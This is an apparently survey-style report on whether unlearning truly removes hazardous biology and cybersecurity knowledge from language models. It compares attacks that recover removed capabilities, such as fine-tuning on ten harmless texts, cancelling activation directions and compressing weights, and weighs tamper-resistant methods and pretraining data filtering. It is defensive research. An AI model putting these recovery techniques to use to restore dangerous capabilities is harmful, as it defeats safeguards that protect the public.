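Each model in the experiment learned the invented facts in only one language, whereas a commercial model may be trained on the same virology in several. The table is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much restricted information a commercial model would reveal, but the results are still a good reason to test a restricted model in every language it supports.

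### Fine-tuning through a service

Customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples, so they can change its weights without seeing them. An attacker could upload hazardous documents to teach the model the forbidden subject again, and the provider could try to block this by screening uploads.

More troublingly, Łucki and colleagues also recovered removed capabilities using harmless examples. They fine-tuned their three restricted models on ten texts from the retain set, which by definition excludes the hazardous material. Accuracy on the biology test rose from 29.9% to 61.6% for the RMU model, from 29.5% to 52.7% for the NPO model and from 27.9% to 57.0% for the model with refusal training. The original model had scored 64.4%, so the three models reached 93%, 70% and 81% of its above-chance accuracy. Their general knowledge scores fell by less than two percentage points. With 1,000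 harmless texts, all three models recovered fully.

Łucki and colleagues suggest that unlearning, like refusal training, relies on shallow features of the model. Most unlearning methods briefly fine-tune the model so that it behaves unusually on one subject. Further training on ordinary text seems to return it towards normal behaviour, and the hazardous answers come back as a side effect.

The researchers trained the weights directly rather than through a commercial service, which might restrict how customers can train. But screening the training texts would probably not have stopped them, because the texts contained nothing to screen out. For the same reason, a customer could undo the restriction by accident, for instance while adapting a model to a company's correspondence.

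The provider can still apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model, as Li and colleagues proposed, and keep its safety classifiers running. It cannot safely assume that a test result from before fine-tuning still holds afterwards.

### Recovery with full access to the weights

Someone with the weights can do everything described so far and also intervene inside the model while it runs. The table shows the share of the removed capability that was recovered, calculated from the biology scores that Łucki and colleagues report.

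| Intervention | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| Reading an answer from inner layers | 17% | 35% | 59% |
| Text found by searching with the weights | 73% | 53% | 61% |
| Removing a small set of weights | 74% | 39% | 64% |
| Cancelling one direction in each layer's activations | 101% | 51% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless texts | 93% | 70% | 81% |

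Every attack stronger than reading answers from the inner layers recovered more from RMU than from the other two methods. An evaluator who had only read those answers would have ranked RMU as the safest of the three. NPO resisted the stronger attacks best, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by six percentage points, compared with one for RMU.

The attack in the fifth row probably recovered all the accuracy RMU had removed because RMU uses a single random direction for every hazardous text. Łucki and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning, estimated the direction of the change in each layer and cancelled it. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. The attack did not change the weights, so they must still have contained the knowledge after unlearning.

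Xiang and colleagues used a similar method on their multilingual models. They used only English questions to measure how unlearning one group of authors shifted the activations, then reversed that shift in a model that had unlearned different authors. This restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in a 9-billion-weight Gemma model, and it worked to some extent in all five languages. Random shifts of the same size helped much less. The percentages are upper limits because they chose the strength of the reversal by testing it on the same facts they wanted to recover.

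Baser and colleagues fed the edited model a learned set of numbers along with the question, without changing its weights or inner layers. These numbers don't have to correspond to any words, so the search for an effective input has far more freedom than it would with text. The method restored the original answer for 80.07% of edited facts, compared with 49.0% for plain text. An input learned on a model edited with one technique also worked on models edited with others, so the techniques probably share a weakness.

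Baser and colleagues studied edits that replace one answer with another, not the unlearning of a whole subject. Their result is therefore important for a provider that edited out a person's address, but it is weaker evidence about a model that has unlearned virology.

Several of these experiments also used the original model to work out what to reverse. An attacker who had the original would not need to attack the restricted copy, so these experiments are more useful as evidence that knowledge survives than as examples of realistic attacks. Fine-tuning on harmless text does not need the original model, and Łucki and colleagues also developed a version of the direction method that works without it.

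The weaknesses extend beyond RMU and NPO. Che and colleagues (2024) tested eight techniques for removing capabilities against a series of ready-made attacks. Łucki and colleagues report that all eight were susceptible to some extent. They add that attackers do better when they adapt to the particular method, so results from ready-made attacks probably understate what can be recovered.

In principle, compressing a model could unintentionally undo unlearning. People who run open-weight models often compress them by rounding the weights to save memory. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.52 and an unlearned weight of 0.54 both become 0.5, and the change made by unlearning disappears. The risk should be greatest for unlearning methods that alter each weight only slightly to protect useful abilities. Testing the full-precision model would not reveal the problem, so the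 compressed version needs its own test.

### Hidden knowledge or fresh learning

If a model's score on the unlearned material rises after an attack, unlearning may have only hidden the knowledge, leaving it in the weights, or unlearning may have removed it and the model learned it again during the attack.

Recovering a capability through input text or altered activations involves no training, so the model cannot have relearned the material. Relearning is also unlikely to explain the fine-tuning result. After fine-tuning on ten harmless texts, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the biology test's 1,273 questions correctly, and those texts are very unlikely to have contained 400 answers about hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set, which covers that subject, worked about as well for RMU and somewhat worse for NPO. If the models had been relearning the subject,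 the relevant texts should have worked clearly better, even though there were half as many of them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two explanations. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the fact if the resulting weights would have been just as likely had the other year been the true one. With Y as the answer, θ as the trained weights and U as the unlearning method, this means

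I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I, the mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no clues to one another.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

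If training a model on unrelated facts brings back a fact that had been removed, the removed fact must still have been in the weights. For example, the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain does not help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out, so a model that recovers the second date after training on facts like the first can't have inferred it from them.

They ran the test mainly on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, with 628 facts for training and 157 for testing each time. The facts came from a list of dated twentieth-century events, a general knowledge test, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. They tuned each so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

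After the extra training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached with the same training. This figure overstates the share recovered because it does not subtract chance. If the original model scored 65% and guessing scored 25%, a model that had lost everything would still get 38% on Deeb and Roger's measure. A model at 88% would score about 57%, and subtracting chance from both scores gives a recovered share of about 80%, which still means that most of the information had survived.

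Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until the model was nearly useless, with accuracy of 25% on knowledge it was meant to keep. They could still recover much of the information about dates that the method was meant to remove.

The dates provide the most convincing evidence of the three sets. Some of the apparent recovery on WMDP might come from skill at guessing from the options, but that skill helps little when all four options are years from the same period.

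### The corrected birthday experiment

Deeb and Roger also checked whether their extra training taught the model facts it had never seen. They invented people with random birth years and trained a model that had never learned these years on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so at least in this case the extra training taught the model very little about the facts it was tested on.

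Deeb and Roger then taught the invented birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and made it unlearn them. In the first version of the paper, the extra training brought the birthdays back, as it had with the other facts. But a reviewer's question led them to discover that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they removed the duplicates and reran the experiment, RMU still failed, but most of the birthdays unlearned through gradient difference or training on wrong answers did not return. Both methods scored under 35% on Deeb and Roger's measure, which cannot fall much below 25% even when nothing is left.

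The correction makes the test more credible because it shows that the test does not find hidden knowledge after every method. It also casts doubt on tests such as TOFU, which use invented facts added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added this late are superficial and easy to remove, so a method could do well on them and still fail on knowledge from pretraining. A regulator should give more weight to tests on knowledge from pretraining, the usual source of hazardous knowledge.

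One dataset is limited evidence, however, and Xiang and colleagues recovered between half and nine-tenths of facts that they had also added by fine-tuning. They used different methods, unlearned only two authors at a time and tuned their attack to the forgotten facts. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

Deeb and Roger's test could also wrongly suggest that knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact separately, training on some facts would not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger partly checked for this by building a model with knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half, so the original knowledge had to remain. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and the extra training raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective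 hiding, at least in an artificial case.

### How knowledge survives when the answers disappear

Most of these studies conclude that unlearning mainly keeps stored knowledge from reaching the model's answers. Xiang and colleagues found that the early and middle layers of their models processed questions much as they had before unlearning, and that the main differences appeared in the later layers, which turn an internal representation into words.

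Research on accidental forgetting suggests that removed capabilities may be recoverable because the underlying knowledge was never erased. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on biographies of new people. In one version of the experiment, the model's recall of one group of old facts collapsed and then partly returned as fine-tuning continued. The fine-tuning never repeated those facts, so the knowledge that returned cannot have been erased.

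Their explanation starts from the fact that a model's internal representations of different people have a good deal in common. Let α be the strength of this common part, and let δ be the average error signal from the new facts. In a simplified model, the representation h of any old fact changes at the rate

dh/dt ≈ −αδ.

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so the old facts all move together and keep their positions relative to one another. This shift makes the model favour answers typical of the new facts over the old answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift in a model trained on invented biographies, the collapse did not occur. But training also moves each fact slightly in its own direction, and these small movements add up to a loss that reversing the shared shift does not repair.

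Palit and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, so their theory does not directly explain unlearning, but it fits the attacks well. RMU deliberately moves many texts in one direction, and Xiang and colleagues reversed the forgetting of some authors with a shift they had measured on other authors. The theory also suggests that genuine removal would require changing each fact separately, so that no single correction could reverse all the changes.

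A model can retain a measurable trace of a fact even when it no longer answers questions about it correctly. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned twenty facts one after another. Training on a fact raises the probability of the sentence that states it. For the median fact that the model later got wrong, 69% of this increase remained, measured on a logarithmic scale. For facts on which the model failed every question, about two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. The newer facts seem to have interfered with recall of the older ones without erasing them.

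News reports do not always separate this kind of accidental forgetting from deliberate unlearning. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts recovered up to 84.3% of "forgotten" training facts. That figure is a maximum, and models can forget training facts without anyone trying to remove them, so on its own it should not count as evidence that a particular unlearning method fails.

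A study by Anthropic researchers is closer to the exploit-code order because it concerns deliberate unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, they examined 23 versions of models that appeared, on standard tests, to have lost nearly all of this knowledge. In 14 of them, the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong ones for most of the questions the model could previously answer. The researchers partly restored the knowledge by changing a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons. They do not claim that complete removal is impossible, and the other nine versions did not show this sign of surviving knowledge.

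### Where the diagnosis is less certain

Unlearning might also delete knowledge that the model can quickly relearn. Suppose a method actually deleted a set of facts about a virus but left related knowledge, such as the vocabulary, similar organisms and laboratory techniques. A few relevant documents might then be enough for the model to reconstruct many of the other deleted facts. The model would be learning, but so quickly that it looked like recovery. The attacks with harmless texts and altered activations make this a poor explanation for RMU and NPO. It could still apply to a better method that passed those tests and failed only when the attacker supplied hazardous material.

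An attacker ends up with the capability whether fine-tuning uncovers hidden knowledge or teaches it afresh, but the difference affects what a provider can be expected to achieve. Hidden knowledge is a defect of the removal method, and a better method might fix it. Fresh learning from hazardous documents is unavoidable, as Łucki and colleagues say, because a model that can learn other material can learn this too. A regulator could reasonably require that harmless fine-tuning not restore a capability, but a requirement that no fine-tuning ever restore it would be almost impossible to meet.

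The original model's score can also be a misleading baseline. When Baser and colleagues gave their learned inputs to unedited models, the share of factual questions answered correctly rose from 35.8% to 55.1%. Ordinary questioning had evidently failed to draw out much of the information stored in those models. A restricted model might therefore answer more questions correctly under attack than the original did in a normal test, so a recovered share above 100% is not necessarily an error.

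All these results come from models with at most 9 billion weights, and nearly all concern facts rather than skills. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology because the cybersecurity scores had fallen too little to give stable results. Deeb and Roger say that their test is hard to apply to a skill such as coding, because practice on some programming tasks improves performance on others. If a model regained the ability to write exploits after training on a few programming exercises, their test could not show whether the skill had been hidden or newly learned.

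## Unlearning methods built to resist reversal

Since 2024, researchers have designed several unlearning methods to withstand fine-tuning. Attacks recover much less of the removed knowledge from models treated with the best of these methods than from models treated with RMU or NPO. However, the evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion weights, and other researchers who repeated the tests found less support for some of the strongest claims.

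### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, propose a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training:

1. Unlearn the hazardous subject with an ordinary method. Tamirisa and colleagues used one that pushes activations on hazardous text towards random vectors.
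2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. At several points along this attack, work out which change to the weights would make the attacked copy do worse on hazardous text. Apply that change to the unattacked model.
4. In the same update, train on harmless text so that the model stays useful. Then return to step 2.

The objective is to minimise

λ₁ E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ L_retain(θ),

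where θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model still does badly on hazardous text.

For L_TR, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded predictions spread evenly over all possible word fragments, which kept the prediction error on hazardous text high throughout the simulated attack. When they used the more obvious option of rewarding high prediction error directly, the errors were very large during the attacker's first few steps but soon fell.

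The extra computation is considerable. Repeating the cycle 750 times takes 48,000 simulated attack steps, and the researchers used eight high-end graphics processors to train an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. They acknowledge that applying the method to larger models would be difficult.

They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average accuracy on WMDP.

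| Subject | Original model | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

In biology, the recovered share was 88% for RMU and 22% for TAR. But TAR lowered accuracy on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A gentler setting for biology reduced this loss from 12.6 points to 4.8 but raised biology accuracy after the attacks to 39.9%.

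Some attacks did much better than average, especially those that train only a small set of added weights or use unusual learning rates. An earlier version of TAR also failed against attackers who trained first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, which brought biology accuracy back to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added this attack to the simulations, accuracy fell to 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. The result also suggests that TAR works best against attacks its developers anticipated, which is a serious limitation for a model they cannot recall.

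TAR may leave the hazardous knowledge in the model. When it resists an attack, fine-tuning on hazardous text also damages the model's general abilities, so the attacker ends up with a poor model. An honest user whose training data includes some hazardous biology could get the same result. Fine-tuning on economics texts worked normally, raising economics scores by five points and the hazardous biology score by only two.

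A second version of TAR protects a model's refusals instead of its unlearning, and its results were weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the model complied with 63.9% of harmful test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) later found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attacks without fine-tuning could also weaken this version.

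### A result that depended on the shuffle

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known re-test of TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues reply to two of its findings in an updated version of their own paper.

One finding was that input text alone could bring back hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to their retain set, which contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to lose. They report that the weakness disappeared after they cleaned the data and trained new models.

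The other finding was that TAR's resistance to a 1,000-step attack depended on the order in which the attacker's examples were shuffled, which should hardly matter to a durable safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the result and traced it to a software library that overrode their random settings. As a result, their test attacks had used only shuffles already used in training. With the fault corrected, resistance was consistent across shuffles for the first 500 steps but varied at 1,000. Their published scores now average three runs of each attack.

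The reply is candid and successfully defends the 500-step result, but 500 steps is a short attack. Tamirisa and colleagues assume only that an attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, which allows attacks thousands of times longer. An attacker can also try several shuffles and keep the most successful one, so a regulator should ask for the defence's worst result across many runs as well as its average.

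### Looking for weights where small changes do little

Simulating whole attacks is expensive. A cheaper idea is to look for weights surrounded by similar weights that also lack the ability, so that an attacker has to move further to restore it. Researchers call this sharpness-aware minimisation, because it avoids weights where the loss changes sharply nearby. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026), which applies the idea to models that handle images, describes it as training against the worst small disturbance of the weights. For unlearning, the objective is

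min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + λ L_retain(θ).

Here δ is a disturbance no larger than ρ. At each step, the algorithm estimates the disturbance that would do most to restore the hazardous knowledge, then changes the weights to lower the forget loss with that disturbance applied. This adds roughly one gradient calculation per step, which about doubles the computation needed for the forgetting part of training.

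In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) report that the technique significantly improves resistance to relearning and jailbreaks. Two other groups reported less favorable results. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested it on models with 100 million weights and found that its protection deteriorated considerably under stronger attacks. Their longest attack was 500 steps.

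*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested sharpness-aware NPO on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The test used Deeb and Roger's attack, which trains the model on some of the unlearned facts and tests it on the others. After the attack, plain NPO scored 57.1% on cybersecurity and sharpness-aware NPO scored 57.7%, compared with 57.6% for the original model, so the knowledge came back completely in both cases. In biology, plain NPO scored 66.7% after the attack and sharpness-aware NPO scored 61.9%. The original model had scored 64.0%, so nearly all the knowledge came back even with the sharpness-aware version.

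Both groups were promoting their own methods, so they had little incentive to tune a rival's method carefully. Xiao and colleagues also report the same five figures for one sharpness-aware combination on two different datasets, which appears to be a copying error. Still, the reported recovery was complete, so the error would have to be very large for the method to have succeeded.

### Leaving shared representations alone

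The method in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* is based on a different explanation of why unlearning can be reversed. Sondej and Yang argue that ordinary unlearning mostly damages representations that hazardous and harmless knowledge share. An attacker's training text relies on the same representations, so fine-tuning on it repairs them and the hazardous answers return.

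Training a model to unlearn the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" can make "Paris" less likely by weakening the fact itself, but also by damaging the model's representation of "capital" or of sentences with this structure. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, unlearning this sentence disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it disrupted the France sentence.

CIR filters out the shared part before changing the weights. For one position in a text, the usual change to a weight matrix W is

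ΔW = −η g aᵀ,

where a is the activation entering the layer, g is the gradient arriving from later layers and η is the step size. CIR first removes from a the part that lies along the average activation, which gives a′. It then removes the directions in which activations vary most across the forget set, known as principal components:

a_filtered = a′ − Σ (a′ · vᵢ) vᵢ.

Here the vᵢ are the 24 leading components. CIR filters g the same way, using 36 components, and multiplies the two filtered vectors to get the weight change. The forget loss penalises any overlap between a layer's current and original outputs on hazardous text.

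CIR adds little computing time. Unlearning 112 biology facts or 165 cybersecurity facts from an 8-billion-weight Llama model took about five minutes on one graphics processor, including the tests after each pass through the data. Sondej and Yang then ran Deeb and Roger's attack for 100 passes through the training facts. They report that the reduction in accuracy that remained was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best rival method in biology, and 30 times as large in cybersecurity.

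These ratios make the improvement look larger than it is, because the rival's lasting reduction was close to zero. A 15-point reduction in accuracy, for example, would be 30 times as large as a half-point reduction. The scores after the attack are more informative.

Sondej and Yang claim "near ideal robustness" for CIR in biology, and Xiao and colleagues' re-test largely supports this. After the attack, CIR scored 29.7% in biology, a recovered share of 12%, and 37.2% in cybersecurity, a recovered share of 37%. The cybersecurity result is far better than that of plain unlearning but not near ideal. Sondej and Yang also report significant weakness in cybersecurity, and they suspect that guessable questions account for some of it.

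### The 0.1% threshold

Sondej and Yang also claim that unlearning becomes vulnerable once it causes even 0.1% damage to general performance, measured by loss on the retain set rather than accuracy. If the loss is 2.5 per word fragment, a 0.1% rise makes the correct fragment only about 0.25% less probable on average, which no user would notice.

The evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs on cybersecurity questions. In each run, the researchers measured the model's accuracy when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then attacked the model. The attack never restored accuracy above the level measured at the 0.1% point, so it seemed to undo only the forgetting that came afterward.

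The pattern is interesting, but it is weak evidence for a threshold of exactly 0.1%. All 50 runs used variants of CIR on one model and one subject. Sondej and Yang also found the threshold by trial and error, as the highest value that fitted these runs, so testing it would require new runs.

Xiao and colleagues' results fit the rule poorly. They stopped one CIR run on cybersecurity when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen only 0.1%, and the attack still raised accuracy by 17 points. When they combined CIR with RMU to unlearn historical dates, the loss rose about 10%, but the attack raised accuracy by less than 7 points. These results do not strictly refute the rule, since Wikipedia text is not the retain set, and most of the forgetting about dates may have happened before the loss had risen 0.1%. Keeping side effects small is still reasonable, but a regulator could not use 0.1% as a pass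 mark, because a small rise in loss does not show that the forgetting will last.

CIR also depends on a forget set of short sentences that state separate facts. Sondej and Yang say that fully covering biology or cybersecurity would take orders of magnitude more facts, which experts would have to compile and keep secret. They also say the filter is unsuitable for general tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the representations involved are common. Exploit writing probably raises the same problem, since it relies on representations used throughout ordinary programming.

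### Minor components

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why filters like CIR's work. They split a model's activations into principal components and measured how unlearning and relearning changed each one. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, where activations vary most. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

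In their simplified theory, the fraction of the change in component k that an attack reverses is approximately

R_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

where σ_k² is the component's variance, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 95% of the change in one component. In a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses only 3%, and the attacker would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%. Xiao and colleagues add that even a long attack may fail there, because minor components carry details specific to each fact, and training on other facts gives no consistent push towards restoring them. This reasoning would not apply to an attacker who trains on the forgotten facts themselves.

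Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the leading components before calculating the forget loss. Because CIR filters the weight change and MCU changes what the loss measures, a developer can use both. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, measured after Deeb and Roger's attack in every row except the first. "Basic loss" means CIR's forget loss without its filter.

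| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 49.8% | 54.6% | 64.3% |
| Basic loss | 58.8% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| Basic loss, CIR | 29.7% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Basic loss, CIR, sharpness-aware | 31.4% | 28.5% | 36.9% |
| Basic loss, CIR, MCU | 26.4% | 31.6% | 30.9% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU without CIR lowered the biology score only from 58.8% to 57.5%. In cybersecurity, the combination with sharpness-aware training did better than the combination with MCU. However, Xiao and colleagues omit that result from their main table and describe sharpness-aware training as inconsistent. General knowledge fell by at most 1.3 points in the last three rows.

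MCU also needed more training steps than CIR alone to reach the same level of forgetting, about twice as many in cybersecurity and one and a half times as many in biology. Its results depend on how many components it removes. Removing only two in biology gave a score of 36.7% after the attack, worse than CIR without MCU. Xiao and colleagues chose the number of components partly by looking at scores after the attack, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

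They also tried an attack aimed at MCU, in which the attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations. Accuracy reached only 28.0% in biology and 28.7% in cybersecurity. MCU also improved on CIR in two other models, but an 8-billion-weight Qwen model still scored 36.4% on cybersecurity after the standard attack.

### Training a fresh copy on the unlearned model's outputs

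All these methods start from the original model's weights. Lee and colleagues tested whether this makes unlearning easier to reverse. They trained small models on English and Korean text, treated Korean as the ability to remove, and trained a comparison model on English alone. Then they trained one of the bilingual models to imitate the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When fine-tuned on Korean, the imitating model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model that started from random weights and was trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

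Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, uses it after ordinary unlearning:

1. Unlearn the ability with an existing method. The result is the teacher.
2. Make a damaged copy of the teacher by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the copy to match the teacher's outputs on ordinary text until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities worth keeping.

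The damaged weights are

θ_copy = (1 − α) θ_teacher + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets the extent of the damage. With α at 0 the copy is the teacher, and with α and β both at 1 it is a new random model. In step 3, the algorithm minimises the difference between the two models' predictions. The copy learns what the teacher does on ordinary text, while the damage breaks up whatever the teacher's weights still hold beneath the surface.

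More damage gives more protection but requires more training. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forgotten subject for 500 steps at several learning rates and counted the most successful attack. Plain unlearning failed quickly under the same attacks. UNDO also doesn't require labelling the whole training set. Lee and colleagues needed labels for only 0.01% of it.

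These results come from models with 100 million weights, on artificial tasks such as removing Korean, or removing multiplication while keeping addition. On a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, Lee and colleagues applied much less damage and distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge under seven kinds of attack, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resisting relearning and keeping general knowledge. Lee and colleagues expect developers with more data and computing power to do better, but nobody has shown this on a large commercial model.

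A provider facing the exploit-code order would probably still find 60–80% of the cost of retraining its largest model prohibitive. But providers often distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones anyway, and applying unlearning to the large model first would then add little cost.

### The largest attacks each method survived

Shankar and colleagues list the lack of standardised evaluation among the field's open problems, and the attacks used to test these methods are hard to compare. In the tests of TAR and UNDO, attackers trained the model directly on the hazardous or forgotten subject. The figures for CIR and MCU come from Deeb and Roger's attack, which is designed to detect knowledge hidden in the model rather than new learning.

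In the table, a method survives a WMDP attack if the recovered share stays below a quarter. For distillation, the standard is a model retrained on filtered data.

| Method | Largest attack survived | Who tested it | Model size (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 500 steps (22% recovered in biology, averaged over 26 attacks); results at 1,000 steps vary with the shuffle | Tamirisa and colleagues, its developers; Qi and colleagues found the variation | 8 billion |
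| Sharpness-aware NPO | None of the 100-pass attacks | Xiao and colleagues, developers of a rival method | 8 billion |
| CIR | 100 passes in biology (12% recovered), but not in cybersecurity (37%) | Xiao and colleagues, developers of a rival method | 8 billion |
| CIR with sharpness-aware training | 100 passes (16% recovered in biology, 11% in cybersecurity) | Xiao and colleagues, developers of a rival method | 8 billion |
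| CIR with MCU | 100 passes (4% recovered in biology, 20% in cybersecurity) | Xiao and colleagues, developers of MCU | 8 billion |
| Distillation after unlearning (UNDO) | 500 steps, on artificial tasks | Lee and colleagues, its developers | 100 million |

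## Limiting capabilities during pretraining and later training

An unlearning method has to find knowledge that training has already spread through the model's weights, whereas a developer who acts earlier can keep the knowledge out or confine most of it to weights set aside for it. Fine-tuning on ten harmless texts undid most of the effect of RMU, an unlearning method, but models trained without hazardous biology papers withstood an attack that used about 300 million tokens of such material.

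This makes it hard to comply well with an order against a model already in use. If the provider built the model with removable parts and one of them matches the order, the provider can delete that part. Otherwise, it can train a replacement or rely on filters and ordinary unlearning until its next model is ready.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training. Their pipeline has three steps:

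1. Build a blocklist. A 70-billion-weight Llama model picked out key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set.
2. Search every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training set. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed at this point.
3. Send the rest to a small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, which estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. Remove those above a threshold.

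The classifier is there to rescue harmless text, such as public health advice that mentions pathogens.

The researchers trained one model with 6.9 billion weights on unfiltered data and others of the same size on filtered data. Their strong filter removed every document that the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

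The researchers detected no loss from either filter on tests of general knowledge, common sense or language. On WMDP biology questions with the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored no better than chance. With the options visible, they answered correctly somewhat more often than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous subjects.

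Filtering held up much better under attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million text fragments. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier methods applied after training had. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

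This is the best evidence of durable removal in any test on models of this size, but the attack was small. It used about 0.06% as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, because WMDP cost over $200,000 to produce. That seems plausible for weapons knowledge itself, which few people can write down, but less so for the related biology, since the forget set consists of research papers and a patient attacker could collect more.

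The unfiltered model was also fairly weak. The researchers stopped extending its training once it scored 50% on WMDP biology, where chance is 25%, so the filters only had to prevent a gain of 25 points. A commercial model learns far more from each document and may infer some of the filtered information from the remaining data.

Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. Exploit writing falls somewhere between the two, since a filter could remove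 exploit tutorials but not the ordinary programming skills needed to write exploits.

### The cost of retraining to comply

O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used about 0.83% of the computation that went into training a model, and the filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors. This adds little computation for a developer already planning to train a new model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading developers increasingly filter their pretraining data.

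A provider that receives an order after release has to repeat pretraining as well as filter the data, and pretraining accounts for about 99% of the computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of text fragments, so a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion fragments, would need about 280 times as much computation as one of O'Brien and colleagues' models. The provider would then have to repeat the instruction tuning, refusal training and safety tests, and the model its customers receive might behave differently in ways unrelated to the order.

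The cost of filtering multiplies if different users or countries are entitled to different abilities, because each version of the model requires a separate training run. One regulator might want exploit writing removed and another might want virology removed, while a vetted laboratory needs both abilities. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call these separate runs prohibitively costly for the largest models.

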